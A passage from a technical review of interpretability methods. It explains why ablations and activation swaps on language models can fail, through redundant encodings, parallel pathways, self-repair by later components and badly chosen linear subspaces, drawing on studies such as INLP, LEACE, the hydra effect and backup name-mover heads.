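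A successful refit also doesn't guarantee that the network can still use the information. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) studies a soft filter that shrinks some directions without deleting them. New probes had an average balanced accuracy of 0.893 both before and after the filter, because a probe can compensate for a weaker signal with larger weights. The network's later layers cannot adjust their weights to compensate.

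### Removing every direction a probe can find

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) extends the single ablation to multiple directions. The researcher trains a linear probe, projects out its direction, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. They then remove all the collected directions from the running network and compare the damage with that from removing a random subspace of the same dimension.

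Jiang applied this test to two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on the tasks. The table shows the drop in task accuracy on a scale from 0 (no drop) to 1 (a drop to chance).

| Model and task | Accuracy of a new probe after erasure | Loss from erasure | Loss from a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Parity | 0.54 (chance 0.50) | 0.71 | 0.02 |
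| Mamba, Parity | 0.64 (chance 0.50) | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Pythia, bracket depth | 0.42 (chance 0.09) | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Mamba, bracket depth | 0.49 (chance 0.09) | 0.71 | 0.10 |

Removing a linear probe's direction from the pretrained Mamba model lowered task accuracy by only 0.02%, but removing a larger set of linear directions destroyed most of the performance. The model solved the task, and the probe read the parity from its last layer with 97.9% accuracy. Replacing the whole activation at the answer's position one layer earlier recovered 97.5% of the difference in score between two inputs. Without the larger ablation, these results could easily have been mistaken for good evidence of a nonlinear code.

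Redundancy may not fully explain why that ablation failed. The activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so removing the probe's direction barely changed them. Jiang recommends checking this variance before interpreting any single-direction result.

In the small networks, removing one direction reduced performance by at most 4.9% on Parity and the rearrangement task. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) reduced it by between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, compared with at most 0.039 for random subspaces.

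### Results that did not fit

The tenth combination was Mamba on Parity, with an average loss of 0.46 and large differences between training runs. In one run, removing only 23 directions with INLP brought a new probe down to 51.4% accuracy, and the network still solved the task perfectly. This is the only case in the small networks where the erasure was complete and the loss was zero.

This run is weak evidence of a nonlinear code, because Jiang erased the parity after the last layer, where normally only a normalisation step and a linear readout remain. If the readout still produces the right answer, a linear probe should usually be able to find it too. Either the probe missed a linear signal, or the overall length of the activation encoded the answer and the normalisation step could turn that into a linear signal.

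Where the variable is erased also affects how to interpret the large losses. The variable in these tasks is the network's own answer, and in eight of the ten combinations Jiang erased it after the last layer in every run. Removing the answer just before the readout has to reduce performance. The experiments therefore show convincingly that ablating one direction can miss information the network uses, but they are weaker evidence about variables used midway through the computation.

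The bracket task does include earlier layers, but there INLP reached its limit of 100 directions in every small network without bringing the probe down to chance. Removing 100 random directions out of 128 also caused large losses, from 0.31 to 0.64. The comparison is clearer with 32 directions, where the transformer lost 0.83, against 0.04 for random directions, and the two Mamba architectures lost 0.56 and 0.67, against at most 0.03. The two recurrent architectures, LSTM and GRU, lost 0.57 and 0.73, but they also lost 0.28 and 0.14 with random directions.

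Only 4 of the 16 runs on pretrained models reached chance within the 256-direction limit, and losses varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on Parity). Jiang attributes the incomplete erasure to greater redundancy in wider networks. However, the number of steps INLP takes does not measure the number of copies. In the noisy example, removing the single direction that connects the average "true" state to the average "false" state would leave both averages at (0, 0). Every linear score would then have the same average for true and false states, so removing one direction is enough.

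*LEACE* (2023) introduced an erasure method based on this principle. Its formula needs no repeated training and is designed to change the activations as little as possible. In the part-of-speech experiment by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, INLP removed 765 directions and did less damage than random directions did, while LEACE needed to remove only 45. Random subspaces did little harm in most of Jiang's experiments, so general damage is less of a concern there. Repeating those experiments with LEACE would still show more precisely how much of the loss comes from the variable.

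Neither method shows that the encoding was linear. A 256-dimensional subspace can contain a nonlinear code as well as a linear one, and deleting the subspace would destroy both. The researcher still needs a successful swap to show that the network uses a linear form of the variable.

### The most readable layer and the most damaging one

Jiang also compared, layer by layer, how well a probe read the bracket depth and how much damage removing its direction did.

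| Model | Layer with the best probe | Loss there | Layer with the largest loss | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

In all three models, ablation did the most damage at an earlier layer than the one with the best probe. A researcher who intervened on Mamba at the layer with the best probe would have seen almost no effect, although the same intervention four layers earlier had a large one. The result did not extend to Parity, where the two layers were the same in Pythia-160M and ablation had no clear effect at any layer of Mamba. These comparisons also ablated only a single direction, so they show where a network is sensitive to losing one direction but don't establish where it needs the variable.

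In *LEACE*, erasing part of speech from BERT had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, although linear probes predicted part of speech most accurately at earlier layers. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where an intervention should have an effect, whichever erasure method the researcher uses.

### Probes that have to use every copy

Another approach is to make the probe use all the copies. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, studied whether versions of BERT use the grammatical structure of a sentence. Earlier work had edited activations by following a probe's gradient until the probe predicted a different structure, and had found no effect on a version of BERT trained to answer questions. If the probe used one copy and the model another, the edit would have changed only the copy that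 the model didn't use.

To look for redundancy, they divided BERT's 768-dimensional activations into two halves and estimated how much information each contained about a word's depth in the grammatical tree. In the original model, the halves contained about 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a unit of information, like the bit) and the whole activation contained 2.7, so the halves largely repeated each other. But a variable along one direction that runs through many neurons would also appear in both halves, as the diagonal example shows. The measurement is evidence that neurons share the information, but not that the model has two separately usable copies.

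Dropout probes were designed for activations that hold the same information in two places, A and B. During training, a dropout layer hides a random selection of neurons from the probe in each batch. A probe that relied on A alone would fail whenever A was hidden, so it learns to use B as well. Researchers then turn dropout off and use the probe's gradient to edit the activation, which changes both A and B.

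Edits based on ordinary probes for word depth had little or no effect on the original BERT model. When Tucker and colleagues hid 40% of the neurons from the probes during training, the edits had a much larger effect, in the direction expected from grammar. For example, in "The man saw the girl and the dog [blank] tall", an edit towards the reading that groups "the girl and the dog" together made plural verbs more likely.

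Dropout probes also changed the results for the question-answering model, with larger and more consistent effects on three sets of ambiguous questions. Part of the improvement came from longer training, because one type of ordinary probe had a small effect when trained for up to 100 passes through the data instead of 30. In two other models, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit changed the predicted probabilities by more than 1%. Those models always predicted that the second sentence followed, so they may not have used grammar for this task.

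A dropout probe changes more of the activation, and a larger edit can have side effects. Reassuringly, the edits moved the answers in the predicted direction, and inserting the correct grammatical structure improved the question-answering model's performance on a new set of questions. Dropout does not always help, however. Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, edited an image classifier to reflect whether a picture showed an animal or a vehicle. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 53% with an ordinary linear probe and to 54% with dropout. In a simulated traffic task, dropout made no significant difference.

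Training can also reduce redundancy. Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, reserved 16 of the 3,072 dimensions in the language model Phi-3-Mini for signals about five topics, such as dogs and programming. They first supplied the correct signals during training, then trained the model to produce them itself. Afterwards, linear probes averaged 71.9% accuracy on the other 3,056 dimensions, compared with 82.3% on the original model's full activations. Accuracy for a topic without a reserved signal fell by only 1.6 points. The model had lost some of its other copies of the topic information, and changing the 16 dimensions was enough to steer its writing. A network may or may not keep such copies, so researchers have to test for them in each case.

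### Pathways that are active in parallel

The same information can also reach the output through several components at once. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) examined how a transformer called AION-1 estimates a galaxy's redshift, a measure related to its distance, from images and brightness data. Replacing each galaxy's image with a compact blob lowered the estimates' R² (the share of variation in redshift they explain) from 0.931 to 0.556. The loss was largest for the most spread-out galaxies, which suggests the network uses a galaxy's spatial extent.

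Of the 12 attention heads in the first layer, one gave the best linear probe for spatial extent, with an R² of 0.767. Setting this head's output to zero changed the R² of the redshift estimates by less than 0.002, because every head carried some of the information and no single head was necessary. A probe on the other 11 heads together reached an R² of 0.771.

The researchers then used LEACE to erase spatial extent from the first layer's combined output. The R² of a linear probe on the average over all tokens fell from 0.903 to 0, but returned to 0.909 after the next layer's attention step. Individual tokens may still have carried information that cancelled out in the average, and attention, which weights tokens unequally, may have made it detectable there again. The network may also have recomputed the extent from other features of the image. The erasure still lowered the score of a redshift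 probe at the end of the network from 0.918 to 0.865, a larger loss than in a control with shuffled labels.

Components can be redundant even when directions are not. Several attention heads can write the same variable along one direction, so that the direction is necessary even though no single head is. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating one unit that responds to grammatical function words had a negligible effect on a language model's predictions. It recommends removing the feature's direction instead, because this affects all the units that carry the feature. This works if those units share a direction; otherwise, the researcher has to remove the whole subspace their directions span.

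### Intervening on several pathways together

A joint intervention is simple once the pathways are known, but finding them is hard. A network with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) avoids testing every combination by learning which sets are worth patching. The method starts with large sets, to find effects that appear only when several components change together, then gradually reduces the set size to identify the components that matter. On three language models, this did better on all the paper's measures than training with single components throughout.

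When a group of neurons is small, a researcher can test every subset of it. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons for each two-step question in a series and tested all 4,096 subsets. One question required a model to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before it could reach the answer "Scar". Replacing the neurons' activations with those from a question about the main character made the model prefer "Simba". Across three small language models, replacing all 12 neurons' activations changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, there were two subsets with no neurons in common, and replacing the activations of either one was enough to change the answer.

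Changing either part was enough here, which is nearly the opposite of overdetermination, where changing either part alone does nothing. Yavuz also found that subsets had somewhat less effect than the sum of their neurons' separate effects, whereas under overdetermination they would have more. The pattern fits contributions that mostly add up until they outweigh the original answer. It was most common when the model only slightly preferred that answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for a slight preference after seeing some of the results. The study may also have missed redundant neurons, because Yavuz selected the 12 by their individual measured or estimated effects.

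Researchers can therefore look for redundancy in a fixed order. They start with the cheapest check and move to joint interventions only if the information survives or the behaviour does:

| Test | Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Refit a linear probe after the ablation | It recovers | The ablation did not remove the information, so its effect on the task says little about necessity |
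| Erase all linearly readable information at the site | Performance drops far more than with a random subspace of equal size | The network depends on the erased directions, and the first ablation was too narrow |
| Intervene on several sites or components together | The joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects | Parallel pathways kept the behaviour intact |
| Erase all linearly readable information at the site | Performance survives | The form of the encoding is still open |

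### When behaviour survives complete linear erasure

The last result in the table is the most likely to prompt a claim of nonlinear encoding, and it supports that claim better than a failed single-direction ablation does. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear probes can often recover information after linear erasure, so the network might be able to recover it too. Alternatively, the network may not need the variable, or may receive it through a pathway that bypasses the site.

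Later layers may also compute the variable from other variables that the erasure left intact. In the Othello example, relative colour m and the player to move t determine whether a disc is black. If all four combinations of m and t are equally common, the average activation is the same for black and white discs. Linear erasure of black and white then removes nothing, so the network's behaviour does not change.

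A researcher could narrow down the explanations by erasing the linear information from both the base and source activations and then swapping everything that remains at the site. If the pairs differ only in the tested variable and the network switches to the source's answer, the remainder still carries something that determines the variable's effect. The site is therefore relevant, but the remainder could hold either a nonlinear code or the ingredients for a later computation. If the answer does not change, and swapping the intact activations does not change it either, the network is probably getting the variable from elsewhere.

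Erasing the nonlinear information as well would be a more direct test, but no reliable method exists. Jiang points to earlier work in which an erasure method blocked one kind of nonlinear probe, but another kind could still recover the variable. Researchers can therefore verify that linear probes fail after an erasure, but not yet that the information is gone.

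## Did other components make up for the change?

Even if a network has no spare copies of a variable, an ablation can fail because later components respond by making up for part of the lost effect. This is called self-repair.

### Direct and total effect

Researchers measure self-repair by comparing two effects of the same ablation. Both concern the logit, the raw score that a language model gives each possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so each makes its own contribution to the final score. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish the following:

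- The direct effect is the change in the score when one component's output changes and every other component keeps its original output.
- The total effect is the change in the score when later components are free to respond.

Suppose component A adds 2 to the score of the right answer. Component B, in a later layer, reads A's output and subtracts 0.7 times that amount, or 1.4. Everything else adds 3.

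| State | A | B | Everything else | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 2 | −1.4 | 3 | 3.6 |
| A removed, B held at its original output | 0 | −1.4 | 3 | 1.6 |
| A removed, B free to respond | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3.0 |

The direct effect of removing A is −2, but the total effect is only −0.6. Self-repair is the difference between them, 1.4. A researcher who measured only the total effect would underestimate A's direct contribution by 70%.

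No component takes over from A in this example. B was opposing A's contribution and stopped when A was removed. But a network could show the same direct and total effects if it had a component C that adds nothing at first and 1.4 once A is removed. These two measurements therefore can't distinguish between the two mechanisms.

### Name movers and their backups

The best-known case of self-repair comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". The paper traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Three of them, the name movers, attend from the last token to "Mary" and raise its score. Two others, the negative name movers, also attend to names but lower their scores.

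The margin, meaning the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one, averaged 3.56. The researchers removed a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. Removing all three name movers at once lowered the margin by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then searched the damaged network for heads that directly affected the output, and called the strongest eight "backup name movers". In the intact network, four of these behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two attended to both names equally, one favoured the first mention of the wrong name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout during training, which trains a network to work without some of its parts.

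### The hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still have encouraged it in GPT-2. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with its output from each of 15 other prompts, and measured how the direct contributions of later layers changed.

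"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that ablating an attention layer that supported the answer often made a later attention layer contribute more. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred word, also lowered it less after the ablation.

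For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The MLP layers' share of the response grew with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 they accounted for almost all of it. So even in the study that named the hydra effect, much of the recovery came from components that had been lowering the answer's score.

### Imperfect and noisy repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to individual attention heads and ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, for example, they ablated each head on a million tokens of training data and focused on the 2% of tokens where the head had its largest direct effect. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

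Part of the repair required no response from any attention head or MLP. Before computing the final scores, a transformer divides the last activation by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the activation, so the network divides by a smaller number, S', and everything that remains counts for more. The resulting change in the score is

(S/S' − 1) × original score + (S/S') × direct effect

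If the original score is 10, the direct effect is −0.5 and S/S' is 1.02, the score changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% difference in the divisor offsets more than a third of the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough.

A few neurons in the last MLP layer accounted for much of the remaining repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the strongest compensating neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many such neurons opposed the answer less after the ablation than before it. Different neurons compensated on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators for a particular head on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

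Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Two studies from 2026 looked for clearer patterns in it, one by searching systematically for backup components and the other by varying the strength of the intervention.

### Finding backups by removing the primary components

A backup can be hard to find in an intact network. Suppose that an output is

q + (1 − q) × b

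where q is 1 if the primary component is present and 0 if it is absent, and b is the activity of a backup, normally 1. While the primary component is present, the backup contributes nothing, so removing or adjusting it has no effect. It looks exactly like an irrelevant component. Once the primary component is gone, the backup supplies the entire output.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore compare each component's importance before and after removing a chosen primary set:

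1. Remove the component from the intact network and record how the scores of all words change.
2. Remove the primary set and record the new scores as a reference.
3. Remove the primary set and the component together, and record how the scores differ from this reference.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3.

The measure of size gives more weight to words to which the intact network assigns high probability. A shift that changes all scores by the same amount does not affect it. The components whose effect grows most are the best candidates for backups.

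In the main test, on GPT-2 small, setting the outputs of the three name movers to zero lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29. Gong and colleagues then ranked the other 141 heads and checked how high the eight known backups came. They scored the ranking by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Their method reached 0.941, while the best score computed from the intact network alone reached 0.665. Measuring importance only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so comparing the network before and after the removal improved the ranking.

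The ranking also depended on which heads the researchers removed. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. The 16 closest sets, used as the primary set, gave an average AUC of about 0.40.

These results partly depend on how Wang and colleagues identified the backups, since they also looked for heads that mattered after removing the name movers. To reduce this dependence, Gong and colleagues built a second reference set using only measurements of the intact network. It contained five heads, three of them among the original eight, and the method found them with an AUC of 0.983.

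A ranking can have a high AUC and still contain many errors near the top. Only four of the eight top-ranked heads were known backups, and only six of the top twenty. Some of the others may be real backups that the original study missed.

### Where the repair in GPT-2 came from

Gong and colleagues also report how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin:

| | Intact network | Name movers removed |
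|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin for the whole network | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The eight known backup heads gained 1.11, the change that the usual account of this circuit emphasises. The other heads gained 1.17. Their combined effect had favoured the wrong name before the ablation and slightly favoured the right one afterwards. About half of the heads' compensation therefore came from outside the known backups.

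The backups made up for some of the damage. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the eight backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that self-repair has a single explanation. In their account, the components that seem to compensate already oppose the signal in the intact network, and an ablation only removes this opposition. They tested this by varying how much of the signal was left.

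They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, the researchers identified a core of one or two neurons with a large effect on the verdict. If a core neuron has the value a on a statement and a' on its partner, they set it to

(a + a')/2 + λ × (a − a')/2

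λ sets the strength and direction of the signal left in the neuron. With λ = 1, the neuron keeps its original value. With λ = 0, it takes the midpoint of its values on the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes them. With λ = −1, it takes its value on the other statement, as in an interchange intervention.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much various later components contributed to the correct verdict at each strength. They propose that, between λ = 1 and λ = −1,

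contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is a constant for each component and type of statement, and γ measures how the component responds to the core. If γ is negative, the component supports the correct verdict more as the signal weakens, and the researchers call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, it passes the signal on, and they call it a relay.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions that the core could influence, each belonging to a neuron or another small part of the network. γ differed reliably from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions are weak evidence about networks in general, because the researchers had selected directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

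They fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at those two points, depending on the model. However, simple curves predicted the points better, and the responses levelled off when the signal went beyond −1. The results support a smooth, roughly proportional response but don't establish an exact linear law.

The network's weights provide some evidence that this coupling exists before any intervention. Components whose input weights aligned better with the direction in which the core writes tended to have a larger |γ|, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

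Setting a neuron to zero may not remove its signal. Suppose a core neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 2, so setting the neuron to zero on the true statement corresponds to λ = −2, which reverses the signal and takes it well past the value for "false". On the false statement, the same ablation corresponds to λ = 2, which strengthens the original signal.

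### Do backups switch on, or does opposition end?

The two accounts can describe the same component, although Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the primary components fail and Ahmad and colleagues say that nothing new switches on. If a component's own contribution is 1 and γ is −1, it contributes nothing at full signal (λ = 1), ½ at half signal and 1 when the signal is gone. It looks dormant in the intact network because its own contribution and its response to the signal, both fixed, cancel out. The backup in the formula q + (1 − q) × b behaves this way if q can take values between 0 and 1.

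The accounts differ in substance only if "switching on" means a backup stays inactive until the signal falls below some threshold. Partial ablations can test this, and Gong and colleagues ran them by scaling down the name movers in steps.

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Size of the backups' output, relative to the intact network | Average loss of margin from removing a backup |
|---|---|---|
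| 0% | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 |

Each step added almost the same amount, with no sign of a threshold. Ahmad and colleagues would predict this, although averaging over eight heads could hide thresholds that differ between heads.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small directly, by swapping the outputs of two of the three name movers between sentences with the names exchanged. Seven of the circuit's ten heads in later layers responded roughly in proportion to the signal, all with a negative γ. By far the strongest response, with a γ of −0.886, came from a negative name mover, a head already known to oppose the answer. The next strongest was −0.127, from a backup name mover.

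One backup, the head numbered 10.6, behaved differently in the two studies. Its direct contribution tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 when Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers, but the head showed no measurable response when Ahmad and colleagues swapped two of them. It may respond only when the third is also missing, which would make it act more like a switch. But Gong and colleagues report the head's direct contribution, while Ahmad and colleagues report its total effect.

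"Opposition" is also a misleading word for most of the backups. As a group, they supported the right name even in the intact network. A negative γ means only that a component helps less when the signal is strong. Rushing and Nanda speculate that this happens because several heads can do the same task, and the first to do it leaves a sign that the task is complete, so later heads do less. In support, they found that the backups begin to move names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

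In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how much each mechanism contributes. Using the same kind of sentences about two people, they removed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name. Changes elsewhere in the model restored 0.97 of the lost margin. Heads that lower the predicted name's score lowered it less, which accounted for 0.32 of this. All other heads and MLP layers together accounted for 0.51, and most of the rest came from normalisation.

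This supports a mixture of mechanisms, but the 0.51 is hard to interpret. It is a net figure for all the components that Gupta and colleagues had not classed as suppressing the answer, and it may include some that had opposed the answer and then stopped. The evidence favours gradual responses over sudden switches. It doesn't support the claim that all self-repair comes from components ceasing to oppose the answer, because normalisation also plays a part.

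### How much can self-repair hide?

Self-repair can hide the effect of an ablation completely. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues removed heads that contributed 0.80 to the margin, and the margin rose by 0.07. When they held the main compensating heads at their original outputs, the same ablation lowered the margin by 0.73. A researcher who saw only the first result would have concluded that the model didn't use the removed heads.

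Larger models in the same family repaired less of the damage. In Pythia-12B, removing heads that contributed 0.85 to the margin lowered it by 0.58. If this trend holds for other tasks, self-repair is a weaker explanation for a failed ablation in a large model than in a small one. Gupta and colleagues have shown the trend only for sentences about two people, in the Pythia and OPT families.

Repair was incomplete in most of the other experiments, so the raw scores can still show an ablation's effect when accuracy doesn't. Researchers should also look at individual inputs, because the average effect may be near zero only because the network repaired too little on some inputs and overcorrected on others.

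Most of these studies ablated whole heads or layers. Ablating the core neurons in the true/false experiments is closer to a linear intervention, since each neuron writes along a single direction in the residual stream. None of the studies removed a direction found by a probe, but there is no obvious reason why later components would respond to the loss of a signal only when a whole head is removed.

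### Can self-repair defeat a swap?

Self-repair should matter less for a swap than for an ablation, because a swap leaves nothing missing for other components to replace. But realistic values are not enough to prevent it. McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda both found self-repair when they ablated components by inserting values from other inputs.

Whether repair can stop a swap from working depends on what the later component responds to. Suppose the network gives the base input's answer when the margin between the two answers is positive, and the source input's answer when it is negative. Component A contributes 2 to this margin on the base input and −2 on the source input.

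| What the later component does | Intact | A removed | A swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Subtracts 0.7 times A's contribution | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Adds 2 if A contributes nothing | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Adds 2 if A's contribution differs from its original value | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Adds the difference between A's original and current values | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the second row, the counterweight makes both answers less certain, but the swap still works because the counterweight's contribution changes sign with A. In the third row, the later component fully compensates for the ablation but has no effect on the swap.

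Only the components in the last two rows block the swap. The fourth row is the simplified model of self-repair that McGrath and colleagues use. The two components that block the swap need A's original value, which A no longer supplies, so they have to get it from a part of the network that the researcher left unchanged, such as another token position or another direction in the same activation. The disc in Othello-GPT that regained its original colour after an edit may be an example.

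Self-repair can therefore restore the old answer after a swap only if the network has a second source of the old value, so this kind of failure is partly a case of information being spread out or redundant. Replacing every activation at one layer removes all such sources, and no later component can recover the old answer.

A counterweight that is too weak to stop a swap alone can still make it fail if another component also supports the old answer. Suppose another component always adds 1 to the margin. Without the counterweight, swapping A changes the margin from 3 to −1, so the swap works. With the counterweight from the second row, the margin changes from 1.6 to 0.4, so the network still gives the base's answer.

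The true/false experiments are a realistic example of a swap that fell short. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core neurons' values with those from the partner statement, then added up the margins for true and false statements.

| Model | Margin in the intact network | Margin after the full swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.78 | 3.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.50 | 4.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.76 | 8.46 |
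| Mistral-7B | 11.59 | 5.03 |

If these neurons alone carried the verdict, the margin should have become negative. Instead it fell by 53% to 57%, and the models still favoured the correct verdict on average. Ahmad and colleagues treat this drop as the core's share of the effect, which probably overstates that share, because a swap changes the signal from 1 to −1, twice as far as removing it would.

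Support from elsewhere seems to be mainly why the verdict didn't change. If the margin changes roughly in proportion to the core's signal, the part that doesn't depend on that signal is the average of the two figures. In Llama, this is about 5.7, almost three times the part that does (2.1). The counterweights must have weakened the swap to some extent, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

Normalisation probably matters less when an activation is swapped between closely matched inputs, because the activation's length changes little. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. By contrast, when Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation divisor fell on about 91% of tokens if they replaced the head's output with values from unrelated text, and on all tokens if they replaced it with zeros.

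### Freezing later components

The most direct test for self-repair is to prevent it. The researcher saves the outputs of later components in the intact network, performs the ablation, and repeats it while holding the suspected components at their saved outputs. The additional loss in the second ablation measures how much those components had compensated in the first.

Freezing also helps distinguish self-repair from copies. A copy that is active throughout has the same output before and after the ablation, so holding it at its original output changes nothing.

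The researcher shouldn't freeze every later component, because that would leave only the direct effect, and many variables influence the output only through later computation. In GPT-2 small, for example, a group of heads keeps the name movers from attending to the wrong name. If a researcher froze the name movers and then removed these heads, they would seem almost irrelevant. A carry in an addition problem would probably seem irrelevant for the same reason if everything after the tested layer were frozen.

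Freezing components can cause a large additional loss of margin even if they aren't backups. Gong and colleagues froze eight heads whose activity rose and fell with that of the name movers, though only three were known backups. The margin fell by 1.97, far more than when they froze the known backups. In Pythia-2.8B, Gupta and colleagues removed heads that contributed 0.89 to the margin, yet the loss of margin rose to 1.77 when they froze the compensating heads. Frozen outputs can conflict with the rest of the altered computation, so researchers should also freeze randomly chosen components for comparison.

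Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, a more selective alternative that changes what one component passes to particular later components and leaves its other connections unchanged. Researchers can test for the effect of normalisation by keeping the divisors at their original values during the ablation. When Gong and colleagues did this, their method found the backups more accurately, with the AUC rising from 0.941 to 0.983. The growth in the backups' importance was therefore not just a side effect of normalisation.

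### Joint ablations and partial strengths

If the later components are known, the researcher can also ablate them together with the original one, as in the test for parallel pathways. This shows whether the components can replace each other, but not whether the later ones were active from the start, so it works best when combined with freezing.

Varying the strength of the ablation can help show how other components compensate. The researcher removes a quarter, a half and three quarters of the component's output along the direction of interest, and plots the raw score each time. A steady decline that is smaller than the direct effect suggests that other components compensate in proportion to the amount removed. A flat stretch followed by a sudden fall suggests that they compensate only up to a limit, though a score that depends nonlinearly on the removed signal could produce the same curve.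 Weak interventions are also less likely to push the network into a state that no real input would produce.

| Test | Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze suspected components during the ablation | A much larger loss than with random components | These components were compensating |
| Freeze suspected components during the ablation | No additional loss, but a joint ablation does great damage | The components hold copies that were active throughout |
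| Vary the strength of the ablation | Compensation grows in proportion | The response already existed in the intact network |
| Replace the remaining sources of the old value during a swap | The predicted answer appears | The old value had been reaching the output by another route |

The best first check after a failed ablation is to measure the raw scores with the ablation at partial strength, because this requires no guess about which components compensate. If the scores don't change at any strength, and freezing the later components that changed most makes no difference either, self-repair is unlikely to explain the failure.

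## Did the search for a linear subspace itself go wrong?

A linear swap can also fail because the search found the wrong subspace, even though the network encodes the variable linearly. The opposite error, in which a search succeeds for a variable that the network doesn't use, matters just as much. Researchers usually confirm a rival explanation by rerunning the linear search with another variable, more positions or a different layer and seeing whether it now works. If the search can make this opposite error, its success is only weak evidence for the rival explanation.

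### Too few dimensions

Suppose a network stores the season as a point on a circle, and keeps all other variables in other dimensions:

- spring = (1, 0)
- summer = (0, 1)
- autumn = (−1, 0)
- winter = (0, −1)

Later layers respond to the season nearest to the stored point. A researcher looks for a single direction to swap and settles on (0.94, 0.34).

| Base and source | Point after swapping one direction | Nearest season | After swapping both dimensions |
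|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, autumn | (−0.77, −0.64) | autumn | autumn |
| Spring, winter | (−0.20, −0.44) | winter | winter |
| Spring, summer | (0.44, −0.20) | spring | summer |
| Summer, winter | (−0.64, 0.77) | summer | winter |

There are 12 ordered pairs of different seasons. This direction gives the right result for six of them, and no other direction in the plane does better. Swapping both dimensions works for all 12. A researcher who allowed only one dimension would find an IIA of 50% and might suspect a partly nonlinear code.

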